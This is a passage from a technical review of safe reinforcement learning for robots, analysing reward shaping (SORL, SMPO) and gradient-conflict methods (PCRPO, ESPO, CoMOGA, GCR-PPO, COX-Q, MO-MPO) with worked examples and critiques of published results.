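so the guarantee holds for any κ below about 1.71. Δ is largest at κ = 0, where the safety critic plays no part. The guarantee therefore comes from the terminal penalty, and the shaping only weakens it. Any benefit from the shaping has to come from faster or steadier learning.

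The theorem rests on three stated assumptions: failure follows within H* steps of entering an irrecoverable state, the lowest reward is negative and the highest positive, and it is certain whether a state counts as a failure. The proof in effect also needs deterministic transitions, because it assumes that the robot can stay safe for ever from any state that is not irrecoverable. If every action in a state carries a one-in-ten chance of a fall, the state is not irrecoverable, because the robot may survive, but no action guarantees its safety.

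The published condition also divides by 1 − γ/γ_safe, so it is undefined when the two discount factors are equal. This flaw in the formula does not affect the argument, because summing the terms directly gives a finite answer. With both factors at 0.99, the limit on κ falls to about 1.11.

SORL uses soft actor-critic, which adds a bonus for randomness, so its policies never rule out an action completely. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) proves that, in this setting, a large enough penalty keeps the policy safe to within any chosen tolerance above zero. The required penalty depends on the tolerance, which is another factor missing from the simple bound on C.

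### The aggressiveness parameter

In SORL, the designer chooses Δ, which Honari and colleagues describe as the algorithm's degree of aggressiveness. They argue that the closer Δ is to zero, the more SORL favours return over safety. During training, the algorithm tracks the highest and lowest rewards so far, updates C, and then searches for a nearby κ that gives the chosen Δ.

The link between Δ and bold behaviour is doubtful, because lowering Δ also increases the penalty for risk. In the example above, lowering Δ from 80 to 20 means raising κ from 0.34 to 1.37. Once κ passes 1.67, a positive reward just before an inevitable failure becomes negative. A low Δ weakens the worst-case guarantee but makes the everyday reward more sensitive to danger.

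Δ also scales with the reward, so multiplying every reward by ten multiplies Δ by ten for the same κ. In the tests, Δ ranged from about 0 to about 500 across tasks, while in the example it can't exceed 100. A value that suits one robot is therefore a poor guide to what will suit another.

### Seven simulated tasks

Honari and colleagues tested SORL on seven tasks. In four of them, the agent (a half-cheetah, an ant, a hopper or a two-legged walker) had to move forward without falling over or breaking a speed limit. In two others, an ant and a drone had to follow a circle while staying inside boundaries narrower than the circle. In the last, a robotic hand had to turn an egg. They removed the usual bonus for staying upright because it rewards safety indirectly.

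SORL was compared with six methods, all built on soft actor-critic. Lagrangian relaxation and RCPO adjust a multiplier, while RSPO gradually lowers its multiplier to zero. SQRL rejects risky actions, and Recovery RL switches to a backup policy when its safety critic predicts danger. SAC+C uses the terminal penalty without the shaping.

| Tasks | SORL compared with the other six |
| --- | --- |
| Half-cheetah, hopper | Higher return and fewer failures |
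| Ant, circling ant, egg | Fewer failures, similar return |
| Walker, circling drone | Higher return, failure rate close to the lowest |

The comparison with SAC+C is the most informative because SORL differs from it only in the shaping. SORL's advantage on the half-cheetah and the hopper suggests that the safety critic helped there. The paper shows the results as training curves, with no table of figures, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge.

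Two features of the tests favour SORL. Honari and colleagues turned off pretraining for every method so that all started equal, but SQRL, unlike SORL, was designed around a practice phase. They also chose Δ separately for each task, though the other methods' settings were tuned for each task too. Choosing Δ this way weakens the claim that SORL removes the need to fine-tune a safety threshold, because Δ takes the threshold's place. They found that changing Δ by about 50 had a significant effect.

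Each method also appears as a single point on the plot of return against failure rate, though a different threshold would move SQRL's point and a different Δ would move SORL's. When one point dominates another, this shows only that one tuned setting beat another. Comparing the methods themselves would require varying each one's setting and comparing the resulting fronts, for instance by hypervolume.

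Honari and colleagues varied Δ only for SORL, on the walker and the ant, and plotted return against cumulative failures. The ant did better with a high Δ. The walker reached higher returns with fewer failures when Δ was low, and the comparison included negative values, for which the theorem guarantees nothing. They suggest that differences in the robots' dynamics explain this. Another possible reason is that a lower Δ came with a larger κ, and so a larger penalty for risk. Either way, the sign of Δ did not reliably predict how often a robot failed in training.

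### Does a higher shaped return imply dominance?

Honari and colleagues set out to find a shaped reward r̂ with the property

J_r̂(π) ≥ J_r̂(π′) implies that π weakly dominates π′

No shaped reward can have this property in general. A single number ranks every pair of policies, so the property would require every pair to be comparable, which would leave no trade-off to resolve. Delivery routes A and C, for example, are incomparable, but any merged score either ranks one above the other or ties them, and either result would imply a dominance that doesn't exist.

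It is reasonable to require the converse, that if π dominates π′, then π has at least as high a shaped return. The weighted sum J_r − λJ_c always meets this requirement, but SORL does not, because it deletes negative rewards when there is no risk.

A robot that earns reward for distance covered might have two gaits that never lead to a fall. The first moves it forward 0.4 on every step. The second lurches forward 1 and then back 0.9.

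| Gait | Return | Cost | Shaped return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steady | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Lurching | 5.5 | 0 | 50.3 |

The steady gait dominates, with more than seven times the return at the same safety cost, but SORL favours the lurching one because its backward steps incur no cost. The velocity tasks were unlikely to reveal this problem, because a robot that can walk steadily at the speed limit already earns the most reward it safely can on every step and gains nothing by rocking back and forth.

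The converse can fail even if all rewards are positive, because the deduction for risk depends on when the reward arrives. Suppose one policy earns a discounted reward of 10 just before a step with a 10 percent chance of failure, and another earns 9.9 well before a step with a 10.1 percent chance. The first policy dominates. But SORL deducts 6 percent of the first policy's reward, or 0.6, and almost nothing from the second's. Their expected terminal penalties differ by at most about 0.12, so the second policy has the higher shaped return.

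Subtracting κQ_safe from the original reward, without multiplying by its size, would avoid most of these problems. If a failure occurs at step T, the charges on the steps before it add up on average to

κγ_safe (γ^T − γ_safe^T) / (γ − γ_safe)

With γ = 0.99 and γ_safe = 0.6, this is close to 1.5κγ^T unless T is very small. The shaped return is then almost the ordinary weighted sum with λ = 1.5κ, plus the terminal penalty. The robot would receive a warning a few steps before the failure, but the ranking of policies would hardly change.

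SORL's reward also changes with the policy. The same step forward earns less under a less safe policy than under a safer one, because Q_safe depends on what the policy will do next. The policy gradient treats rewards as fixed, so it ignores that a safer policy would raise the shaped reward on earlier steps. SORL stores each shaped reward when the step happens, so with the million-step buffer that Honari reports, training can keep using risk estimates made under a much older policy.

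### Later work by the same group

Adaptive SORL, the version in Honari's thesis, fixes the second of these problems by storing the original rewards and reapplying the shaping at each update. It also adjusts κ automatically. After each policy update, it estimates how a change in κ would have affected the ordinary return, moves κ in the direction that improves the return, and rejects any move that would make Δ zero or negative. Adaptive SORL was among the better methods on the four velocity tasks, but other algorithms dominated it on the two circling tasks and the egg. Its κ also fluctuated considerably during training.

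In *Meta SAC-Lag*, Honari and colleagues went back to a Lagrangian method with a limit on the safety critic's estimate, but adjusted the limit during training. This saves tuning, but the limit no longer represents a level of risk that somebody has agreed to accept. They trained a real robot arm to pour coffee, counting a spill or a collision as a violation. They reported that the arm succeeded more often when they shaped the reward by hand, but moved more smoothly when they treated spills purely as violations.

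### Modulating the reward up to a cost limit

Zhang and Guo (2025), in *Safety Modulation*, also multiply the reward by a factor based on a critic, but they bring back the cost limit d. Their algorithm, SMPO, adds the cost so far in the episode to the critic's estimate of future cost. With Z for this total, the factor is

f = [ b^d / (b^d − 1) ] × (1 − b^(Z − d))

With b = 3 and d = 25, the factor is 0.996 at Z = 20, 0.67 at 24, 0 at 25, −2 at 26 and −8 at 27. The reward barely changes until the robot is close to the limit, which suits tasks that permit some unsafe steps.

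SMPO's gradient also has a term for how a change in the policy would change the critic's estimated cost, and hence the factor. When Zhang and Guo removed this term, reward rose much more slowly and varied more between runs. On six Safety Gym tasks, with three runs each, SMPO kept its cost near the limit and earned more reward than PPO-Lagrangian and another constrained method. Zhang and Guo started the limit at 50 and lowered it to 25 over 50 rounds of training. On one of the harder tasks, the robot learned much less without the looser initial limit.

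SMPO mishandles negative rewards. When the estimated cost Z is above the limit, the factor is negative, so a negative reward becomes positive. In the Goal task, the robot loses reward when it moves away from the goal. At Z = 27, a loss of 0.1 becomes a gain of 0.8, so the robot gains reward by retreating. Z can also be slow to react, because it adds undiscounted past cost to discounted future cost. A policy on course for 50 unsafe steps in an episode of 1,000 starts with an estimated future cost of only about 5, so its reward stays almost unchanged until it has taken about 20 unsafe steps.

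*Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) describes a related fault in a method that multiplies rewards by 1 − δ_t, where δ_t grows with the size of a violation. The factor also shrinks the penalties for wasted power and jerky motion, so a robot can gain from the violation itself and again from the smaller penalties. The paper fixes this by making every reward term positive, for example by rewarding smooth movement instead of penalising jerks.

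### Other sources of early warning

If the designer knows where the obstacles are, a fixed formula can replace the learned critic. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) trains a robot arm to reach past pillars and subtracts a term from the reward based on the arm's position relative to them. In early trials where a collision ended the episode, a policy trained without this term collapsed to a collision rate of 100 percent. The main experiments therefore let the arm pass through the pillars with a penalty, so that the comparison would measure more than a failure to learn. SORL's tasks also end at the first failure, so a similar collapse could make a baseline method look worse than it is.

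In theory, the safest way to add a warning is potential-based shaping, which gives each state a value Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over an endless run these additions cancel, except for the value of the starting state, so the ranking of policies stays the same. But this shaping can still make the best policy harder to learn. *RECREG* (2026) tested an automated form of it on a grid-world task and found that training with one learning algorithm became slightly unstable and settled on a worse policy, while training with another collapsed to the safest behaviour and earned no reward. A different scheme, based on cycles in the description of the task, improved both safety and reward.

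A safety critic can also influence the policy without changing the reward. *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026) adds a penalty to the policy's training loss whenever the predicted cost of an action exceeds a threshold. The stored rewards never change, so they can't become outdated. In *ProSh*, Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025) use a cost critic to adjust the policy's action probabilities before the agent acts, so that the expected cost stays within a budget. They prove a bound on expected cost during training that depends only on the accuracy of the critic for a backup policy.

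## Why one policy struggles to improve both

Training makes small changes to one set of parameters θ, whether it fixes λ, adjusts it or shapes the reward. Those parameters control the agent's behaviour in every state, so a change that raises return often raises cost too. Training can stall because the gradients for raising return and lowering cost oppose each other, because one is far larger than the other, because rare failures make the cost estimates inaccurate, or because the policy is too simple to represent a good compromise.

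### Gradient conflict

Let g_r = ∇J_r be the direction that raises return fastest and g_s = −∇J_c the direction that lowers cost fastest. The two gradients conflict if their inner product is negative:

g_r · g_s < 0

The inner product multiplies the two directions component by component and adds up the results. When the angle between them is more than 90 degrees, the inner product is negative, and the step that best raises return also raises cost. More generally, a small step of size η in any direction v changes return by about η(g_r · v) and cost by about −η(g_s · v).

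Suppose a policy has two parameters, with reward gradient g_r = (3, 0) and safety gradient g_s = (−1, 1). Their inner product is −3, and the angle between them is 135 degrees. Their average is (1, 0.5). Since g_s · (1, 0.5) = −0.5, a step in that direction raises cost, even though both objectives have equal weight in the average.

Gradient projection removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other:

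g_r⁺ = g_r − (g_r · g_s / |g_s|²) g_s = (1.5, 1.5)

g_s⁺ = g_s − (g_r · g_s / |g_r|²) g_r = (0, 1)

A small step along g_r⁺ raises return without changing cost, and a small step along g_s⁺ lowers cost without changing return. A small step along their average, (0.75, 1.25), therefore improves both.

An older approach is the multiple-gradient descent algorithm, which Désidéri published in 2012. It uses the shortest weighted average of the gradients. Here, the weights are 5/17 for g_r and 12/17 for g_s. The table shows the changes per unit of step size for very small steps.

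| Update | Direction | Change in return | Change in cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain average | (1, 0.5) | +3 | +0.5 |
| Average of g_r and g_s⁺ | (1.5, 0.5) | +4.5 | +1 |
| Average of g_r⁺ and g_s⁺ | (0.75, 1.25) | +2.25 | −0.5 |
| Multiple-gradient descent | (0.18, 0.71) | +0.53 | −0.53 |

Projecting only the cost gradient makes cost rise faster than plain averaging does, because the projection removes the part of g_s that opposes the return gradient.

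The weighted sum g_r + λg_s would also improve both scores for any λ between 1.5 and 3. The projected average points in the same direction as the weighted sum with λ = 1.875. In effect, projection sets a new λ at every step from the lengths of the gradients and the angle between them.

### Conflict before the front and on it

Gradient conflict does not mean that a policy has reached the Pareto front. Suppose the delivery robot takes routes A, B and C with equal probability, which gives a return of 6.33 and a cost of 1.67. It has one parameter per route, and the probability of a route is proportional to the exponential of its parameter. The gradients are then

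g_r = (−7, −4, 11) / 9

g_s = (5, 2, −7) / 9

The angle between the two gradients is 175 degrees, so they point in almost opposite directions. Yet a better policy exists, because a mixture of A and C dominates any policy that uses B. The projected average gives the right change, which lowers the parameter for B, raises the one for A and slightly raises the one for C.

However, progress is slow when the gradients point in nearly opposite directions. If φ is the angle between them, the projected average raises return by ½|g_r|² sin²φ per unit of step size. At 175 degrees, this is about 0.4 percent of the gain from following g_r alone.

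Once the robot has stopped using B, it can only choose how often to take C instead of A. The gradients then point in exactly opposite directions, and both projections are zero. No small change improves both scores, so the policy is Pareto stationary. In this example it is also on the Pareto front.

A Pareto-stationary policy can also be far from the Pareto front. If a robot edges along a busy pavement, small changes to its policy may only trade speed against safety, even though a quiet street nearby would be better for both. Projection can't move the robot to that street if every small change on the way makes one of the scores worse.

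Projection also leaves little choice about where on the front training ends. If no step may lower return or raise cost, the robot that began at (6.33, 1.67) must finish with a return of at least 6.33 and a cost of at most 1.67. On the line from A to C, only points with costs between 1.56 and 1.67 meet both conditions. An operator who wanted the mixture with a cost of 1 would need another rule to reach it.

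### Unequal scales, noisy estimates and simple policies

Suppose the designer multiplies every reward by ten. In the two-parameter example, g_r becomes (30, 0) and the projected average becomes (7.5, 8). This still improves both scores, but many algorithms cap the size of each update, and for a step of length 1, cost now falls by 0.05 instead of 0.34. Multiple-gradient descent instead loses most of the improvement in return, measured in the original units, because it makes the two improvements equal in whatever units the designer has chosen.

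*Conflict-Averse Gradient Aggregation for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Hong and colleagues, 2025) shows the effect of gradient scale in a small problem with two functions to minimise. At one of four starting points, the first function's gradient was much larger than the second's. From there, an equally weighted sum ended at a local optimum of the first function, while the paper's method reached the Pareto optimal set from all four starting points.

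Errors caused by noisy gradient estimates are harder to remove. Suppose the true gradients are g_r = (2, 0) and g_s = (0, 1), which do not conflict, but each batch of data estimates g_s as either (1, 1) or (−1, 1) with equal probability. The average of the true gradients is (1, 0.5). Projection changes the gradients only when the estimate is (−1, 1), so the mean update is (1, 0.75). Collecting more batches of the same size does not remove this error, because the projection depends on the noise in each batch.

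When costs are rare, conflict may not be the main problem. In Li and colleagues' navigation tests, gradients in the action space conflicted on fewer than 10 percent of the first 200,000 steps, and on fewer than 2 percent in a task where the robot pushes an object. The main obstacle there was that the critics underestimated cost early on, and changing the direction of an update does not help with that.

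The policy class can also create a conflict that the task does not require. Suppose a robot that drives faster in an empty corridor adds 2 to return and nothing to cost, while driving faster in a crowded one adds 1 to return and 3 to cost. If one parameter sets the speed in both corridors, any increase raises both return and cost. The gradients for raising return and lowering cost are then exactly opposed, and no projection can find a change that improves both. With a separate parameter for each corridor, the robot can raise return and lower cost by speeding up in the empty corridor and slowing down in the crowded one.

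### PCRPO and its three zones

*Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Sel and colleagues, 2024) presents PCRPO, an algorithm that uses projection. PCRPO builds on CRPO, a 2021 method with no multiplier. CRPO raises return while cost is within the limit and lowers cost when it isn't. Near the limit, it can switch back and forth between the two, with each update partly undoing the previous one.

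PCRPO puts a zone around the limit in which it works on both objectives. The designer sets an upper margin h⁺ and a lower margin h⁻, which is negative:

| Expected cost | Update |
| --- | --- |
| Above d + h⁺ | Lower cost only |
| From d + h⁻ to d + h⁺ | Improve both |
| Below d + h⁻ | Raise return only |

On a simulated walker with a cost limit of 40 and margins of 5 and −5, the middle zone runs from 35 to 45. In this zone, PCRPO averages the reward and cost gradients directly if the angle between them is at most 90 degrees, and uses the projected average otherwise. It also limits how much each update can change the policy's action probabilities.

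In the outer zones, the policy can give up return when its cost is above the upper margin, or accept more cost when it is below the lower margin. Its starting point therefore no longer determines the final compromise between return and cost.

The theory behind PCRPO is less convincing than its design. Gu and colleagues argue that the projected average is better under conflict because it is at least as long as the plain average. This can be false when the gradients are nearly opposed. With g_r = (3, 0) and g_s = (−1, 0.1), the plain average has a length of 1.00 and the projected average a length of 0.20. A longer update is also not necessarily better, since the plain average in this example raises cost. Their formal result assumes the gradients are not exactly opposed, and it shows only that the sum J_r − J_c increases, not that each objective improves. A stronger argument for projection is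 that a small enough step along the projected average improves both objectives.

Gu and colleagues tested PCRPO on their own Safety-MuJoCo benchmark and on speed-limit tasks in the OmniSafe library. In Safety-MuJoCo, the walker's reward is its forward speed and its cost is the energy its joints use. Other robots also incur a cost for falling or moving a joint outside a set range. PCRPO had higher reward and lower cost than CRPO on the walker and on a humanoid that learns to stand up.

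On the hopper's speed-limit task, PCRPO earned more reward than three other constrained methods and stayed within the cost limit, which two of them, CUP and PPO-Lagrangian, exceeded. On the ant, it also stayed within the limit and earned a reward similar to the other methods'. The results appear mainly as training curves, so it is hard to judge how large the differences are. PCRPO has no multiplier to tune, but its users still have to choose the margins h⁺ and h⁻. These differed for each robot, as did the cost limit, which was 25 for the hopper and 0.5 for the ant.

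Gu and colleagues varied the margins on the walker. With fixed margins of 20 and −20, cost settled at the edge of the zone. When the margins shrank during training, cost settled at the limit and reward remained good. The published rule removes 1/T of the current margin at each of T steps. If applied as written, it leaves about 37 percent of the original margin at the end, not zero.

Gu and colleagues also found that PCRPO did better on both reward and cost in the standing-up task than a version that projects only one of the two gradients. This agrees with the two-parameter example, in which projecting only g_s raises cost. They present the one-sided version as the method of PCGrad, a 2020 algorithm from multi-task learning, but Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution*, describe PCGrad as symmetric. With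 two objectives, a symmetric version projects both gradients and differs from PCRPO's update only in length. Comparing PCRPO with the plain average in the middle zone would have been more useful, since that would show whether projection helps at all.

### Changing the sample size under conflict

Gu, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Efficiency of Safe Reinforcement Learning via Sample Manipulation*, add a second use for the angle between the gradients. Their algorithm, ESPO, keeps PCRPO's three zones but collects more data when the gradients conflict and less when they don't. If X is the standard number of samples per update, the next batch has

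X(1 + ζ⁺) samples if the gradients conflict

X(1 + ζ⁻) samples otherwise

where ζ⁺ is zero or positive and ζ⁻ is negative. The reasoning is that a direction that improves both objectives is easy to find when the gradients roughly agree, so a noisier estimate will do. Updates that pursue only one objective also use the smaller batch.

| Task | Change in batch under conflict | Change otherwise | Samples used | Saving |
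| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper, speed limit | +10% | −40% | 7.3 of 10 million | 27% |
| Ant, speed limit | +10% | −40% | 7.6 of 10 million | 24% |
| Walker | None | −50% | 6.2 of 8 million | 23% |
| Humanoid standing up | None | −50% | 5.1 of 8 million | 36% |

On a fifth task, where an arm reaches for a target, ESPO used 5.7 million samples instead of 8 million. On average, it used 29 percent fewer samples on Safety-MuJoCo and 25.5 percent fewer on OmniSafe. According to the paper, ESPO also matched or beat the other methods' reward and kept cost within the limit.

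On the walker and the humanoid, ESPO never collected extra data under conflict, so all the saving came from using smaller batches when there was no conflict. A further test on the walker used batches of 1.2X under conflict. Reward improved, but training time rose from 58 to 67 minutes, compared with 71 for CRPO. These tests do not compare ESPO with a method that uses a smaller batch throughout, which might have saved just as much.

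The clearest evidence for the middle zone is a count of the updates in the standing-up task:

| Method | Return only | Both | Cost only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ESPO | 298 | 199 | 3 |
| CRPO | 178 | None | 322 |

CRPO used nearly two thirds of its updates to bring cost back down, while ESPO pursued return in 497 of its 500. If ESPO's batch was exactly half size whenever there was no conflict, its total of 5.1 million samples implies conflict in about 140 updates, which would be most of the 199 that pursued both objectives.

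Gu and colleagues also prove that, with finitely many states and actions, ESPO's shortfall in return and its excess cost both shrink as 1/√T over T updates. The proof also covers PCRPO, which they say had no convergence analysis before. The rate is the same as CRPO's, so the theory does not show that projection speeds up learning in the worst case.

### Several rewards under a safety limit

Some newer methods resolve conflicts between several rewards and keep safety as a limit. Kim and colleagues' algorithm, CoMOGA, looks for the smallest parameter change Δ that gives each reward a required improvement:

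minimise |Δ|² subject to g_i · Δ ≥ ω_i ε|g_i| for every reward i, and J_c − g_s · Δ ≤ d

Here g_i is the gradient of reward i, ω_i is the preference for that reward, and ε is the largest step allowed. In practice, CoMOGA can measure the size of Δ by how much the policy's behaviour changes. If the solution is longer than ε, CoMOGA shortens it. If the current policy already exceeds a cost limit, CoMOGA ignores the rewards and only tries to reduce cost.

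The required improvement grows with the length of the gradient, so multiplying a reward by ten leaves the update unchanged. In the two-parameter example, with cost as another objective, equal preferences and ε = 1, the solution is (0.5, 1.21), which CoMOGA shortens to (0.38, 0.92). This update raises return by 1.15 and lowers cost by 0.54, and its direction is the same if g_r is (30, 0) instead of (3, 0).

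In practice, CoMOGA doesn't treat safety cost as an objective. For example, it keeps improvements in energy saving from reducing speed, but it allows safety cost to rise as long as the predicted total stays within the limit. Its results are therefore only indirect evidence about conflict between reward and cost.

Kim and colleagues compared CoMOGA with four other methods on a two-legged and a four-legged robot. The robots had to follow speed commands while using little energy, under limits on balance, body height and step timing. CoMOGA met every limit and had the highest hypervolume on both robots, with a larger lead on the two-legged one, which falls more easily. It also had the highest hypervolume on four navigation tasks. It came first on three of six tasks without safety limits. On another of the six, a walker task, all but one of the methods did well.

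Replacing the conflict-free update with a weighted sum kept the legged robots within their limits but lowered the hypervolume. Handling the limits with a Lagrangian multiplier instead of the method's own approach made safety unstable. These comparisons isolate the two parts of the method well, although each used only five training runs. The shaded bands in the plots cover only a quarter of the standard deviation, so the results varied more between runs than is visible in the plots.

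Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their policies may cover only a narrow part of the front, because no update is allowed to make any reward worse. The delivery robot that could finish only at a cost between 1.56 and 1.67 had the same problem.

CR-MOPO, from Gu, Sel and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Balanced*, also switches to lowering cost when the policy breaks a limit. Otherwise it looks for a direction that improves the worst-served objective without straying far from the weighted average v_0 = Σ w_i g_i. Leaving out a term that limits the change in the policy, the direction v solves

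maximise min_i { w_i g_i · v } − (ψ/2)|v − v_0|²

The constant ψ sets the penalty for moving away from the average. In the two-parameter example with weights of 1/2, ψ = 1 gives (0.5, 1), which improves both scores, while ψ = 4 gives (0.875, 0.625), which still raises cost. The method therefore reduces conflict but does not always remove it.

CR-MOPO also reduces the effect of noise, either by training the critics long enough to make the gradient estimates accurate or by using a running average of the gradient weights. A running average depends less on the latest batch, which weakens the link between the weights and the noise. That link caused the bias in the earlier example.

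One variant, CR-MOPO-S, counts cost as an objective even when the policy is within the cost limit. On a half-cheetah task with a very tight limit, it had higher reward and lower cost than CR-MOPO and CRPO. Gu and colleagues compare this approach to running down the middle of a road instead of along the edge, where every misstep slows the runner. The result is direct evidence, though from a single task, that treating safety as an objective can help a policy meet a constraint.

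Gu and colleagues also report that CR-MOPO beat the multi-objective method LP3, but the journal and preprint versions of their paper give different scores for a simulated walker with one reward for moving and another for height. The journal version gives CR-MOPO scores above 600 for moving and 800 for height, against about 250 and 800 for LP3. The preprint, *Safe and Balanced* (Gu, Sel and colleagues, 2024), reverses CR-MOPO's scores, with above 800 for moving and 600 for height. If the preprint is right, CR-MOPO may be worse than LP3 on height, in which case neither method would dominate the other on reward.

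### Giving one objective priority

Munn and colleagues' GCR-PPO algorithm handles rewards with many terms. A robot's reward often includes terms for completing the task and "regularisers", such as penalties for high torque or for pushing a joint to its limit. GCR-PPO gives each term its own critic output and gradient. When a task term and a regulariser conflict, it projects only the regulariser's gradient. When two terms of the same kind conflict, it projects both gradients.

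Safety depends heavily on which objective has priority. In the two-parameter example, putting return first gives g_r + g_s⁺ = (3, 1), which raises cost by 2. Putting cost first gives g_r⁺ + g_s = (0.5, 2.5), which lowers cost by 2 and still raises return by 1.5. GCR-PPO, as published, puts the task first and treats joint-limit costs as regularisers. A designer who counts those costs as safety would need to reverse the order.

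GCR-PPO had a higher average reward than ordinary PPO on ten of 13 robot tasks, and the mean improvement across all 13 was 4.6 percent. Most of the improvement came from two tasks. Reward rose from 277 to 330 on a running humanoid and from 23 to 33 on a walking robot that also moves its arms. The mean improvement on the other 11 was about 0.6 percent, and GCR-PPO did significantly worse than PPO on a four-legged robot.

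The improvement tended to be larger on tasks with more conflicting pairs of gradients (a rank correlation of 0.74). This supports the idea that conflict was limiting PPO's performance, although tasks with more conflict also tended to have more reward terms and may have been harder in other ways.

Munn and colleagues then added goals to two tasks, such as keeping the hips at a certain height or using little energy. GCR-PPO improved on PPO by an average of 80 percent on humanoid running but by only 2.6 percent on throwing. Without priorities, the running improvement fell to 30 percent, and throwing was 65 percent worse than with PPO. Symmetric projection can therefore hurt performance if some objectives matter much more than others, because a minor objective can weaken the gradient of a major one.

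Projection also takes time, and in the worst case it made each training run 54 percent longer. The number of possible pairs to check grows with the square of the number of terms, but return and cost form only one pair.

### Conflict in the choice of action

A parameter gradient averages over many states, so it can hide a conflict between reward and cost in a single state. COX-Q, which Li and colleagues tested on driving and navigation, checks for conflict in each state while the agent collects data. It computes how a small change in the action would affect the predicted return and cost, and uses the result to choose which action to try next.

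COX-Q trains several reward critics and several cost critics and treats disagreement among them as a measure of uncertainty. For exploration it uses an optimistic estimate of each score:

return: mean + β_r × spread

cost: mean − β_c × spread

The constants β_r and β_c set the degree of optimism. This optimism leads the agent to favour actions that might bring more reward or less cost than the average estimate. The algorithm applies these formulas at each level of the predicted distributions and then combines the results, using only the high-cost end of the cost distribution.

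In states where the predicted cost is within the limit, COX-Q follows the return gradient alone. In other states, it adjusts the weighted sum of the two gradients to the nearest direction that worsens neither predicted return nor predicted cost. If the action gradients were those of the two-parameter example and λ were 1, the weighted sum would be (2, 1), which raises cost. If the policy also varied each part of the action equally, the nearest acceptable direction would be (1.5, 1.5), which raises return and leaves cost unchanged. COX-Q also shortens the step if the average cost estimate would otherwise exceed the limit.

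The driving tests set the cost limit almost at zero, so the car was nearly always in states where the conflict between reward and cost mattered. Like COX-Q, ORAC explores optimistically, but it does not resolve conflicts. In this comparison, it used the same kind of critics as COX-Q. CAL relies on cautious cost estimates and does not explore optimistically.

| Scenario | Method | Collisions in 2,000 tests | Timeouts | Unsafe events in training |
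| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overtaking | COX-Q | 99 | 0 | 1,665 |
| | ORAC | 97 | 887 | 3,215 |
| | CAL | 186 | 1 | 1,544 |
| Intersection | COX-Q | 12 | 0 | 1,123 |
| | ORAC | 18 | 12 | 3,589 |
| | CAL | 23 | 1 | 739 |
| T-junction | COX-Q | 21 | 5 | 1,794 |
| | ORAC | 28 | 86 | 3,837 |
| | CAL | 36 | 17 | 1,675 |

By resolving conflicts between reward and cost, COX-Q cut unsafe events in training to roughly half of ORAC's number or fewer. In the overtaking scenario, ORAC matched COX-Q on collisions only because it failed to finish 887 of its 2,000 drives. CAL had the fewest unsafe events in training but more collisions than COX-Q afterwards. Each method was trained only once, so the smaller differences may be noise.

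COX-Q's uncertainty estimates are a weak point. It mixes the predictions of all its critics to make learning steadier, but this also makes the critics more alike. Li and colleagues warn that their predictions may then be too similar in unfamiliar situations, where detecting unreliable estimates matters most.

### Projection against a well-tuned weight

Projection with two objectives amounts to choosing a new λ at each step, so it is only worthwhile if it works better than keeping one good λ throughout. There is reason to expect that it does, because the right balance may change during training, and a fixed weight can let a temporarily large gradient push the policy into a poor local optimum, as in a small problem from Kim and colleagues. In their test on legged robots, the conflict-free update also performed better than a weighted sum.

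Munn and colleagues' results, however, suggest that projection may partly substitute for tuning the reward weights. They describe the 13 standard tasks as heavily tuned for PPO, which maximises a weighted sum of the reward terms. GCR-PPO made little difference on most of those tasks. Its largest success was on humanoid running with added goals, where nobody had tuned the weights so carefully. Replacing some of the tuning would still be useful, since tuning takes many training runs, but it is a smaller benefit than finding policies that a weighted sum can't reach.

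Gu and colleagues concede in *Safe and Balanced* that weighted sums can be competitive, citing a 2022 study of multi-task learning by Kurin and colleagues, but argue that these sums may fall short when there are safety limits. PCRPO's published comparisons do not settle this, because they are with CRPO and other constrained methods, not with the best fixed λ from a search. Spoor and colleagues' profiles of return and cost at many values of λ would be a suitable baseline. If PCRPO achieved a combination of return and cost that dominated every point on such a profile, a better choice of fixed weight could not explain the gain.

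## Combining action distributions and learning a range of trade-offs

With a weighted sum, the designer has to choose a new λ whenever the units of reward or cost change. *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proposed MO-MPO, a DeepMind method whose settings don't depend on those units. MO-MPO computes a separate change to the policy's action probabilities for each objective instead of adding reward to cost, and the designer limits the size of each change.

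### One action distribution per objective

The first of the three steps in each MO-MPO update is to train separate critics, Q_r for reward and Q_c for cost. Both estimate the returns from following the current policy. A reward critic that instead assumed later actions would maximise reward alone would overestimate future reward, because the policy also has to keep cost down.

Second, the algorithm finds an improved action distribution for each objective. For reward, this is the distribution q_r with the highest expected Q_r among those close to the current policy π_old:

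maximise E[Q_r(s, a)] subject to E[KL(q_r ‖ π_old)] ≤ ε_r

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is zero when they are the same. For cost, the algorithm minimises E[Q_c(s, a)] within a limit of ε_c. The solutions are

q_r(a | s) ∝ π_old(a | s) exp(Q_r(s, a) / τ_r)

q_c(a | s) ∝ π_old(a | s) exp(−Q_c(s, a) / τ_c)

The temperatures τ_r and τ_c control how strongly each distribution favours its best actions. The algorithm calculates them from ε_r and ε_c.

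Third, it fits a single policy to both distributions:

maximise E[ Σ_a (q_r(a | s) + q_c(a | s)) log π_θ(a | s) ]

A further limit on the total change keeps learning stable. Without it, a policy that could represent any distribution would exactly match the average of q_r and q_c.

The preferences in MO-MPO are the limits ε_r and ε_c. Abdolmaleki and colleagues usually choose values between 0.001 and 0.1 and find that the ratio between them matters most. Very large values destabilise learning because early critics are unreliable, and very small ones slow it down. If the limit for a penalty is too high relative to the limit for the task, the robot may learn to do nothing.

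### Why rescaling a reward changes nothing

The temperature for reward is the value of τ that minimises

g(τ) = τε_r + τ E_s[ log E_a[ exp(Q_r(s, a) / τ) ] ]

where the inner average is over actions from the current policy. Suppose every reward, and so every value of Q_r, is k times as large. At a temperature of kτ, the new function is

kτε_r + kτ E_s[ log E_a[ exp(kQ_r(s, a) / kτ) ] ] = k g(τ)

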